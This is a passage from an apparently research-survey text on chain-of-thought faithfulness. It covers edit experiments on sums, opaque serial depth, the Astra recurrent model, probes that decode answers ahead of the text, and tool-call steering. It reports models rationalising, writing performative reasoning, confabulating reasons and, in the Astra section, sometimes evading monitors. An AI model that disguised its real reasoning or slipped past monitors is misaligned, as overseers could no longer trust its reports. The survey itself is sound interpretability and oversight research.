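Kang and colleagues' experiments on addition show how hard it is to interpret a single edit. They gave GPT-OSS-20B sums such as 111 + 435, which the model can probably do without writing out the steps. They then built 256 chains of thought from one template, so that only the numbers differed:

1. Split the second number: 111 + 400 + 30 + 5.
2. Add the parts in turn: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.
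3. State the total twice, once in "So the sum is 546" and once in a reminder of what to output.

In their first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed a number that a step should have used and checked whether the next number the model produced matched the edit. Averaged over five kinds of step, it did 39.3% of the time. The most surprising case was "So the sum is", where the model only has to copy the total from the line before. It copied the edited total about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

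Kang and colleagues conclude that at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain. The result shows that the model could get the right total from somewhere else, but it might have recalculated that total from the question when the edited one looked wrong. The original and edited numbers also often both had a substantial share of the probability, so the model was drawing on several sources at once, and the figures can't be used to divide the chains into genuine ones and others.

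Edits to more than one place at a time give an idea of what those sources were. These are the results for the step that produces 541:

| What the researchers changed | How often the next sum followed the edit |
|---|---|
| The first 511 | 9.4% |
| The second 511 | 21.1% |
| The second 511 and the addition before it, so that they agree | 52.7% |
| Both copies of 511 | 100% |

The model followed an edited number much more often when other parts of the text supported it. The same was true of its answer to the user. Changing only the last statement of the total never altered the answer, but changing both statements altered it 99.2% of the time. A researcher who edited only the last statement would have concluded that the answer didn't depend on the chain of thought.

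When the two copies of 511 disagreed, the model seemed to rely mostly on the original question. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign of justification, in which the model infers the intermediate sum from the numbers in the question and the correct total. But the model could also have added 111 and 430 directly, without knowing the total. That would bypass the written step without rationalising a finished answer.

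### What the model writes after an error

In the second experiment, the researchers introduced an error into the model's reasoning and let the model write the rest. Two people labelled 60 of the results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did next | Labelled by hand | Labelled by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong total | 3.3% | 11.7% |
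| Recast the error as part of a detour to the right total | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned from the error but gave the right total anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The last kind is the clearest sign that an answer didn't come from the text. In one chain for 148 + 753, the written steps led to 601, but the model then gave the correct sum, 901.

The detours are harder to classify. For 252 + 175, the researchers changed the first part of the 175 to 500, and the model continued with "− 325" and reached 427. Kang and colleagues count this as justification, because the model added an unnecessary step to reach the right answer. But 500 − 325 is 175, so the model could have repaired the sum without knowing that the total was 427.

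Open corrections are ambiguous too. The model may have corrected the step because checking it revealed the mistake, or because the step no longer led to an answer the model already had. The 60 hand-labelled chains are also less varied than their number suggests, since they all come from five addition problems with errors at 12 different places.

These results show that Lanham's measure for inserted mistakes fails to distinguish a model that catches a mistake from one that ignores it. Of the 60 chains, 58 ended with the right total, so counting unchanged answers would classify nearly all of them as post-hoc. Yet 44 of those 58 openly corrected the error, as a model that was using its written steps might do.

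### When the edit changes the mechanism

Freezing the model's attention to its pattern from unedited runs raised the figure for the second 511 from 21.1% to 73.3%. The edit without freezing had therefore changed the process it was supposed to measure.

Another experiment supports this without freezing attention. Kang and colleagues left the text alone and patched in activations from a run on a different sum, where the new number was correct. The model mostly used the new number when they patched a single layer between about 5 and 19, and mostly kept the original when they patched an earlier or later one. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits its context, and that a patch after this check is not detected. Very late patches probably fail because the model has largely determined its output by then.

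Freezing attention is itself a fairly drastic intervention, because it combines an edited number with an attention pattern from another problem, which never happens in ordinary use. The control that uses patterns from edited runs shows that freezing alone doesn't push the model towards the edit.

That control doesn't remove all the side effects. At the "So the sum is" step, both kinds of frozen pattern made the model follow the edit less often than when attention was free, and at the first addition, patterns from edited runs sometimes made it produce stray numbers. Kang and colleagues suspect that freezing damages the model's mechanisms more generally. So 73.3% is not the true rate at which the model relies on its written number. In an unedited run, both copies of the number and the question are all consistent with 541, so there may be no single source that the model used. Still, the experiment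 is good evidence that the plain edit underestimates how much information normally flows from the written number at this step.

Kang and colleagues also tried to find out how the model marks a number as suspect. They used a vector, identified in earlier work, that makes models backtrack more and that they interpret as something like doubt. When they subtracted it from the edited number's activations, the model followed the edit 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%, while random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited activations didn't point in the same direction as the vector, and they call the result inconclusive.

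All of this concerns one easy task. With other prompts, and with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, most steps followed the edit either almost always or almost never. Harder problems should make the written steps more necessary, but Kang and colleagues still expect some rationalisation, because each step of a hard problem can be easy.

### Computing without readable steps

How much a model needs its written steps depends on how much it can work out without them. Lanham's dots gave no benefit in 2023. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman taught models to use dots in 2024, but this took special training. Newer models can use filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes experiments by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on questions that require combining several facts. When 300 tokens of unrelated counting came before the answer, Gemini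 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked facts rose from 18% to 34%. In the paper's own tests, longer filler helped more up to a point, after which the benefit leveled off and then declined.

The effect of filler varies with the task and the type of filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), no type of filler helped Qwen3-235B with an arithmetic task, but every type helped it count variables. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers improved accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or colours cut it to almost zero. No filler worked as well as an ordinary chain of thought. Filler can evidently change how a model approaches a task as well as give it room to compute, so a change in accuracy doesn't measure hidden reasoning alone.

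A transformer's structure explains part of that gap. Information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token. Filler tokens add positions where the network can compute in parallel, but they can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer because they are fixed in advance.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation that a model can do between one readable point and the next:

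$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u \ \text{Depth}(f^u)$$

Here $u$ is any readable point, such as a written token, and $f^u$ is the function that computes it from other readable points. Depth is the smallest number of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that must happen one after another, with any number of others in parallel. (The definition also limits the total size of the computation, to rule out an enormous look-up table.)

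For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ operations, where $T$ is the number of tokens. That comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text's length adds only 20 operations to this limit, so a long row of dots adds little depth. A trained model may use much less than the limit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a standard transformer's depth is proportional to its number of layers if written tokens count as readable and activations don't.

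If a task needs more sequential steps than the model can do without writing text, the model must pass some intermediate results through the text. Editing the right part of the text should then affect the answer, unless the model notices the edit and works around it. However, a person may not be able to understand those intermediate results.

### Recurrent depth in Astra

Some architectures allow more sequential computation before each token. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had used one of them, called *recurrent depth*, in its forthcoming model Astra. Such a model, also known as a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Running a block of 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as 64 separate layers.

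Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about a precedent that other companies might take further (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement and describes it as reassuring, but notes that it leaves some questions open. Greenblatt pointed out that the number of loops might be low for now but easy to increase. Researchers have run one small looped model with 64 loops, but the largest published looped model uses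 only two, and it isn't clear that many loops would be practical at Astra's scale.

A factor of two could also matter more than it sounds. The same post cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without a chain of thought, which would imply that doubling the layers makes the tasks about six times as long. But the experiments behind the estimate had several confounding factors, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

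OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when prevented from reasoning in text, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models could under the same restriction. This takes Lanham's first edit to its limit by removing the whole chain of thought. Some of the tasks required an immediate numerical answer, which left Astra nowhere else to write out its working. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could do had grown about tenfold. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% time horizon without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The estimate is rough, partly because the existing tasks are too short to test the model properly.

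It isn't clear how much of this comes from recurrent depth. Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause that improvement. But that statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to do without a chain of thought. Three days later, in the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) linked that ability to better pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

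Models can now answer more tasks without written steps, and on those tasks we should expect some edits to the reasoning to leave the answer unchanged. Models still need written reasoning for longer tasks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra couldn't hide the reasoning such tasks require inside ordinary, unrelated prose, though it could sometimes evade monitors on tasks that needed little or no written reasoning.

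## Probing activations for an answer the text has not yet given

Cutting a chain of thought short shows whether the model needed the rest, but it interrupts the run. Researchers can instead record the model's activations as it writes without interruption, and train a probe to predict its eventual answer from them. Sometimes the probe correctly predicts the model's answer long before the model states one. If the model keeps writing as if undecided after that point, that text is called *performative reasoning*.

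### Building a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the label. Here it is the option the model finally picks, whether or not that option is right.
2. Choose a layer and a position in the text, such as the last token of the prompt, and record the activation there for each question.
3. Divide the questions into a training set and a test set. All versions of a question must go in the same set, or the probe may do well just by recognising questions it has seen.
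4. Train the probe on the first set and measure its accuracy on the second.
5. Compare it with a reader that sees only the text.

The simplest probe for a yes-or-no label, such as whether the model will answer A, is logistic:

$$P(\text{A} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the probe's probabilities fit the labels. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. For four options, the probe has a separate set of weights for each option and uses softmax to turn the four sums into probabilities.

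A probe's accuracy can vary a lot between layers, and picking the layer that does best on the test questions inflates the score. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies how a model decides whether to intervene, avoids this by choosing layers using only the training data. It also compares the probes with a simple classifier given only the words of the prompt. Before the model started reasoning, the probes did only modestly better than this classifier, so much of what they predicted could be predicted from the wording alone. After the reasoning, they did much better than the classifier.

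A probe that reads one token can miss an answer that the model holds elsewhere. An *attention probe* reads many tokens and learns which ones to rely on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the design to Kantamneni and colleagues. In its simplest form, the score for an option is

$$f(h_1, \dots, h_n) = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j} \, (v \cdot h_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

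where $q$ decides how much weight each token gets and $v$ reads the evidence at that token. Suppose three tokens have evidence of 0.1, −0.2 and 3, and $q \cdot h_j$ is 0, 0 and 4. The third token gets 96% of the weight, the score is 2.89, and the logistic function turns this into a probability of 95%. A plain average of the three would give only 72%. Over thousands of tokens, averaging could bury the evidence completely.

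### Three ways to read an unfinished chain

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention probes on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, cutting off the chains of thought at random points so that the probes would learn to predict the answer from any amount of reasoning. They then tested the probes on 528 held-out questions and, without retraining, on 157 questions from the harder GPQA Diamond.

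At each point in a chain, the researchers compared three predictions of the model's final answer:

| Method | What it uses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | Activations up to that point | It may predict an answer the model hasn't settled on |
| Forced answering | The model itself, made to answer immediately | The interruption may change what the model would answer |
| Text monitor | The reasoning so far, read by Gemini 2.5 Flash | It depends on the monitor's ability and how cautious it is |

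The best attention probe predicted R1's MMLU answers with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the chain of thought. A linear probe that read a single token reached 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, which is about chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token. A researcher who tried only single-token probes might have concluded that the activations contained no early answer.

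On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% as soon as R1 had processed the prompt, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually, though the probe and forced answering were still somewhat more accurate than the monitor.

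The monitor had instructions not to solve the question, to treat neutral discussion of an option as no evidence, and to answer "N/A" if it was unsure. These rules suit a test of whether the text has revealed a choice, but they make the monitor worse at predicting the answer. MMLU is easy for R1, so a monitor that solved the questions itself would probably have predicted most of R1's answers before reading any reasoning. The probe had no such restriction and could use any sign in the activations of which option was right.

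Forced answering may help the model by giving it a few extra steps of computation before it answers, but it can also reduce accuracy. In two smaller models trained on R1's output, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain, while the probe did not. Boppana and colleagues suspect that a model stopped in the middle of an argument may give an answer that fits the last few lines rather than the one its reasoning was leading to.

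### The performativity measure

Boppana and colleagues also compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, measured the slopes in every 5% section of the chain, and averaged the differences:

$$\text{performativity} = \text{average of } \left| \text{slope}_{\text{probe}} - \text{slope}_{\text{monitor}} \right|$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 80% to 95% over a chain, while the monitor's climbs steadily from 10% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.85 per chain, so the measure, which is the difference between them, is 0.70. The text gives the monitor a lot of information that the probe could already extract from the activations.

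| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The figures don't measure how much of the text was performative, so 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of R1's reasoning on MMLU was for show. The probe can also be ahead of the monitor when the value is near zero. If the probe rose from 40% to 90% and the monitor from 20% to 70%, the measure would be zero, even though the probe was 20 points ahead throughout.

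For R1, the difference between the two tests is still very large, and forced answering gives the same result as the probe. The difference is smaller for GPT-OSS, whose value on the harder test is about half its value on the easier one. GPT-OSS's chains have fewer steps, which makes the slopes noisier, and its probe transferred less well to GPQA Diamond, averaging 50.7% there compared with 67.8% for R1.

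The probe's accuracy also rose with model size. Among the smaller models trained on R1's output, its average on MMLU was 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters and 73.4% at 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for R1 itself. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on their written reasoning, although the probes for some layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did not train reliably.

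### Backtracking and shifts in the probe's reading

A model that has already settled on an answer might still write "wait" or "let me reconsider" because those phrases are common in the reasoning it was trained to produce. To look for this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

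These confident chains had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Changes of course are therefore about twice as common when the probe is less confident, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. The abstract's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading is stronger than these counts support.

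The evidence doesn't show whether a written change of mind usually comes before or after the internal one. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe's reading as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond, results for GPT-OSS were mixed, and different thresholds or window lengths changed the trends substantially. In individual chains, the text and the probe's reading can match well. When R1 answered a question about Python, the probe favoured an answer that was right for Python 2 until R1's text noted that the question specified Python 3, and then the text and the reading changed together.

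### Reading a hint that the text leaves out

Probes can also look for the reason behind an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined them with the planted hints used to test disclosure. They worked with three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on four multiple-choice tests. Each hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already filled in as if the model had given it, or a tag in the prompt's metadata. They hinted at every option in turn and sorted the responses by comparing them with the model's answer to the same question without a hint:

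| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Not the hinted option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | Not the hinted option | The same answer as without the hint |

Motivated and aligned responses look the same from the outside because both end in the hinted option. For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed chains that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata", to test the probes on chains that didn't mention the hint. They did not filter the chains for the hints that used filled-in answers. Most of their results come from a non-linear probe called a Recursive Feature Machine, which repeatedly fits a predictor and then gives more weight to the directions in activation space that most affect its predictions.

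This probe could distinguish motivated cases from all the others before the models had written any reasoning, with an AUC of 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen motivated case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%. When the task was only to separate motivated from aligned cases, the early probe did about as well as a text monitor given the whole chain of reasoning. A probe at the end of the chain did much better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, and better by a smaller margin for Llama.

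The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small model, so these results are weak evidence of what a stronger reader could find in the same text. The comparison also favours the probe because Mirtaheri and Belkin trained it on thousands of labelled examples from the model it was testing, while the monitor got only a description of the hint and instructions.

It is also not clear what the probe detects. If a model usually answers correctly without a hint, its responses will usually be aligned when the hint points to the right option and motivated when it follows a hint to a wrong one. A probe could then separate the two fairly well by detecting only whether the model represents the hinted option as correct. Before the reasoning, a probe could also use signs that the model is uncertain about the answer and likely to follow a hint. Both signals could help predict a motivated response without being part of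 the process that makes the model follow the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features help cause the behaviour.

They also trained probes to predict which option the hint had pointed to. At the last token of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Accuracy for Llama was lower but still well above chance. Accuracy was high even when the model had not followed the hint, so being able to decode the hint from the activations is not evidence that it affected the answer.

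Mirtaheri and Belkin tracked this accuracy across the whole chain in one setting, where Qwen answered MMLU questions with an expert's opinion as the hint. At layer 20, it started at 99%, fell towards the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. But each of these probes read a single token, and Boppana's results show how much such a probe can miss. In the middle of the chain, Qwen could still have used attention to retrieve the hint from the prompt without copying it into the activation the probe read.

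### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A powerful enough probe might work out an answer that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for this using parts of speech. They first trained probes to predict whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types, using the activations of an early language model called ELMo. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random type, such as calling every "dog" an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe on these. Nothing about language could help with this *control task*, so the probe could succeed only by memorising which type went with which word. They defined

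$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have got much of its real-task score by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points.

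Boppana's random-label test resembles Hewitt and Liang's but shows less. Hewitt and Liang used words that appeared in both training and test sentences, so a probe could score well by memorising their labels. Boppana's test questions were new, and no probe, however powerful, could predict random labels for questions it had never seen. The near-chance score of 28.2% is good evidence that nothing leaked between the training and test sets, but it doesn't show that the probe was too weak to solve the questions itself. A better reason to doubt that it solved them is that an attention probe only takes weighted sums of activations, which is very little computation for answering exam questions in 57 subjects.

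Larger probes don't always find more, either. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained four probes of increasing size to predict a model's answer to logic puzzles before it began to reason. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% to 95.9% because the larger probes memorised more of them, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, about the level of chance.

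### A settled answer or a good forecast

When a probe can predict the answer from the model's activations before the text gives it, the model may have settled on that answer, or the answer may only be predictable. A teacher can often predict what a good pupil will answer to an arithmetic problem because the pupil will work it out correctly. That doesn't mean the pupil's work was for show. Likewise, the activations might indicate which option is most plausible, and the model might then reach that option by reasoning that could have led to a different one.

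Questions the model gets wrong can show whether a probe tracks the model's answer or the correct one. On 102 such questions, Han and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%. This shows that the probe tracked the model's answer, but the readings came from throughout the reasoning, so they don't show when that answer became fixed.

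A probe may also be detecting the next word rather than the final answer. Before a model writes "B", its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce "B", even if it is about to reject that option. Han and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, at the token just before the first mention of a wrong option. One probe identified the option the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, where chance was 23.4%. Another probe on the same activations identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%. Accuracy for the final answer was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model stated it in the conclusion, and was 85.7% one token before.

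This doesn't explain the early readings on MMLU. When Han and colleagues used an attention probe like Boppana's on Qwen3-8B, it predicted the final answer much better than the next option mentioned. On questions where they could compare the two, the probe was right about the final answer 73.1% of the time before the reasoning first named it, and 90.0% afterwards. The puzzles and the MMLU test used different models, probes and positions, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. A weaker probe can also miss what a stronger one finds. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, a probe that read only the last 64 tokens scored 29.4% a quarter of the way through the reasoning, close to the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter.

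Forcing a model to answer early is a better test than a probe of whether the model could use the answer at that point, because the model has to produce it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model gave its usual answer on 67% of questions when it had to respond without reasoning. The paper takes this to mean that reasoning mostly confirms and sharpens a forecast the model has already made. But the model may change an early answer as it reasons, as it evidently did on the other third of the questions.

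*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines how stable early answers are in four- and six-digit addition. Dalton stopped versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B after each step of their written working and asked for the total. The models were often right straight after the prompt, but their accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end. Dalton counted an answer as committed only if it was right at that point and at every later point tested. At most 18.8% of the runs in any group met this condition halfway through the working, and at most 44.4% did at 80%.

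A model interrupted halfway through a column of digits may give a partial result because that is what the text leads up to, while still holding what it needs for the full sum. The fall in the middle therefore doesn't mean that the model forgot the total. The late recovery could come from finishing the calculation, repeating it or checking an earlier answer. The experiment shows that a model can be able to answer early without having settled on an answer, but it doesn't show which of these processes produced the final total.

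### Whether later text can be real checking

Reasoning can still be useful after the answer has stopped changing. Someone who adds up a bill correctly and then checks it will get the same total twice, but the check was worth doing because it would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer, and calls this text redundant. But that point can be identified only once the final answer is known. A check that confirmed the right answer counts as redundant because the answer had already appeared. When a check corrected a wrong answer, the right one usually first appeared during the check, so the check does not count as redundant. The redundant text therefore excludes most successful corrections, and the checks it does include are mainly confirmations.

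To test the later text more directly, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of the model's reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most. On a set of maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B's largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the size of its second-largest, so the answer usually seemed to be settled in a single step, which they call the *commitment boundary*. Gemma 4 26B often reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

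Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers on either side of the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's work on harder maths problems. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the model kept its answer 27% and 72% of the time, respectively. They conclude that the later text has little or no effect on the answer.

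The two edits were not evenly matched, though. In the first, the model had only the altered part, but in the second it still had all the original reasoning up to the boundary and could copy the answer from there. Changing half the numbers in the later text also altered the answer more than a quarter of the time, so that text did have some effect. Scalena and colleagues warn that the later text may have other uses, and that forcing an answer makes a model commit to one when it might otherwise have kept reasoning.

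Stopping a model once the probe is confident shows how much the rest of the text contributes to accuracy. With R1 on MMLU, Boppana and colleagues could stop at 95% confidence, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The loss of accuracy was usually small in Scalena's experiments too, but on a set of logic puzzles accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, partly because the probe sometimes became confident before the model had reached its answer. Even where the average loss is small, the model may still be checking its answer in the remaining text, because most checks may find no error.

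A fairer test of checking would give the model an error to find. Kang and colleagues did this by planting mistakes in sums, and GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected most of them. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into Qwen3-4B's reasoning about whether requests to a music assistant were safe. They then measured how far the activations at each later step pointed along a direction that separates unsafe requests from safe ones. The disturbance soon faded in easy cases but lasted for several steps in hard ones. Li and colleagues had defined the hard cases as those where the errors changed the model's decisions, so some lasting internal change was to be expected. Still, the brief disturbance in easy cases shows that text can affect the activations even when it does not change the answer.

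### Readable and used

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example of information that probes can read but that models seem not to use. In small models trained on strings of balanced brackets, probes could read how deeply nested each bracket was and how far it was from its partner, even on unfamiliar strings. But removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

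Dalton found a similar problem with addition. Probes could detect whether a 1 was carried into a given column, but when he swapped that information between pairs of problems, the answer changed as predicted in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs. The models may not have used the information the probes found, or the swap may have missed part of how the models represent a carry.

In other cases the information does seem to affect the answer. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* found that probes could predict the final answer before the reasoning began, and that steering the activations along the probes' direction could change the model's answer.

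## Changing activations to test what causes the answer

A probe only reads activations, so researchers have to change the activations, by steering or patching, to find out whether the information the probe reads affects the answer.

### The two procedures

Steering usually goes like this:

1. Choose two groups of runs that differ in the decision of interest, such as runs where a model called a tool and runs where it didn't.
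2. Record the activation at one layer and position in every run, average each group, and subtract one average from the other: $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$.
3. Choose a strength $\alpha$ and the positions to change, then add $\alpha v$ there in new runs that played no part in computing $v$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the decision.
4. Count the decisions that change:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{steered runs where the decision changed}}{\text{all steered runs}}$$

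5. Repeat with a control vector of similar size that has nothing to do with the decision. If it flips as many decisions, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance and not to the content of $v$.

Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two groups share but keeps everything that differs between them. If prompts that lead to a tool call also tend to be longer, $v$ will contain some information about length.

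Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another, so it needs no averages and no choice of strength. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of storing one activation while a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then copying it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation matters for recalling where a landmark is.

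A patch can also be limited to one direction. If $v$ has length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations from the two runs, the patched activation is

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

This replaces the activation's component along $v$ in run B with the component from run A and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Steering the decision to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a tool. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and included some that none of the available tools could meet. A linear probe on activations from just before the reasoning began predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks.

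They computed the steering vector from activations at the same position and tried it on 100 new examples for each direction of change. These are the flip rates at the highest strength:

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
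| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

At the lowest strength, the rates were between 3% and 29%. A control vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so a disturbance of similar size isn't enough to flip them. But this control can't show that the original vector represents the decision itself, because a vector for something closely related, such as how relevant the listed tools look, might also have flipped some decisions.

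In one example, a user asked Qwen to "play baby Shark" when the only tool available was `set_volume`. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, the model reasoned that it couldn't play a song and replied accordingly. With steering, its reasoning included the same mismatch but then suggested that the user might want the song played and that `set_volume` was the tool for it. The model concluded that setting the volume to 100 was correct and called the tool. Neither the request nor the tool's description supported that figure. A confident statement that its supposed source doesn't support is called a *confabulation*.

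Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered reasoning with the original and put each pair into one of six categories. Across both steered models and both benchmarks, the two judges agreed on the category for 161 flips towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered reasoning invented support for the call or dismissed a constraint with a weak excuse. The judges also agreed on 88 flips away from a tool call, and 4 of these fell into those two categories. In most of the others, the steered model hesitated at length, wavered, or argued fluently for its new decision.

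Part of this contrast probably comes from the task. A model that declines to call a tool often lacks a suitable tool or some necessary detail, so arguing for a call requires explaining that problem away, while arguing against one only requires raising doubts. The judges also knew which response was steered, and this may have influenced their choices.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the invented reasons as rationalisation. But the vector may also have changed how the model represented the request or the tool. If it led the model to represent `set_volume` as a way to start a song, the steered reasoning could accurately describe the altered computation.

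In all eight comparisons, the examples that flipped had longer reasoning before steering, on average, than those that did not. For Qwen's flips towards a tool call on When2Call, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens. Longer reasoning may indicate a closer decision, so steering may mostly have flipped decisions that were already close.

It is also unclear when the vector had its effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues added it while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote, including the tokens of the decision itself. So the vector could have pushed the model towards a tool call at the last moment without changing any earlier decision. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* acknowledges the same problem in its own steering experiments and suggests switching the vector off just before the model states its answer.

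The highest flip rates were 18% to 29% with Qwen's reasoning turned off, compared with 26% to 62% with it on. If the written reasoning had no influence on the decision, leaving it out should have made little difference. The vector may have changed the arguments, which then changed the decision, or its influence may have built up over the longer text.

### Moving features between prompts

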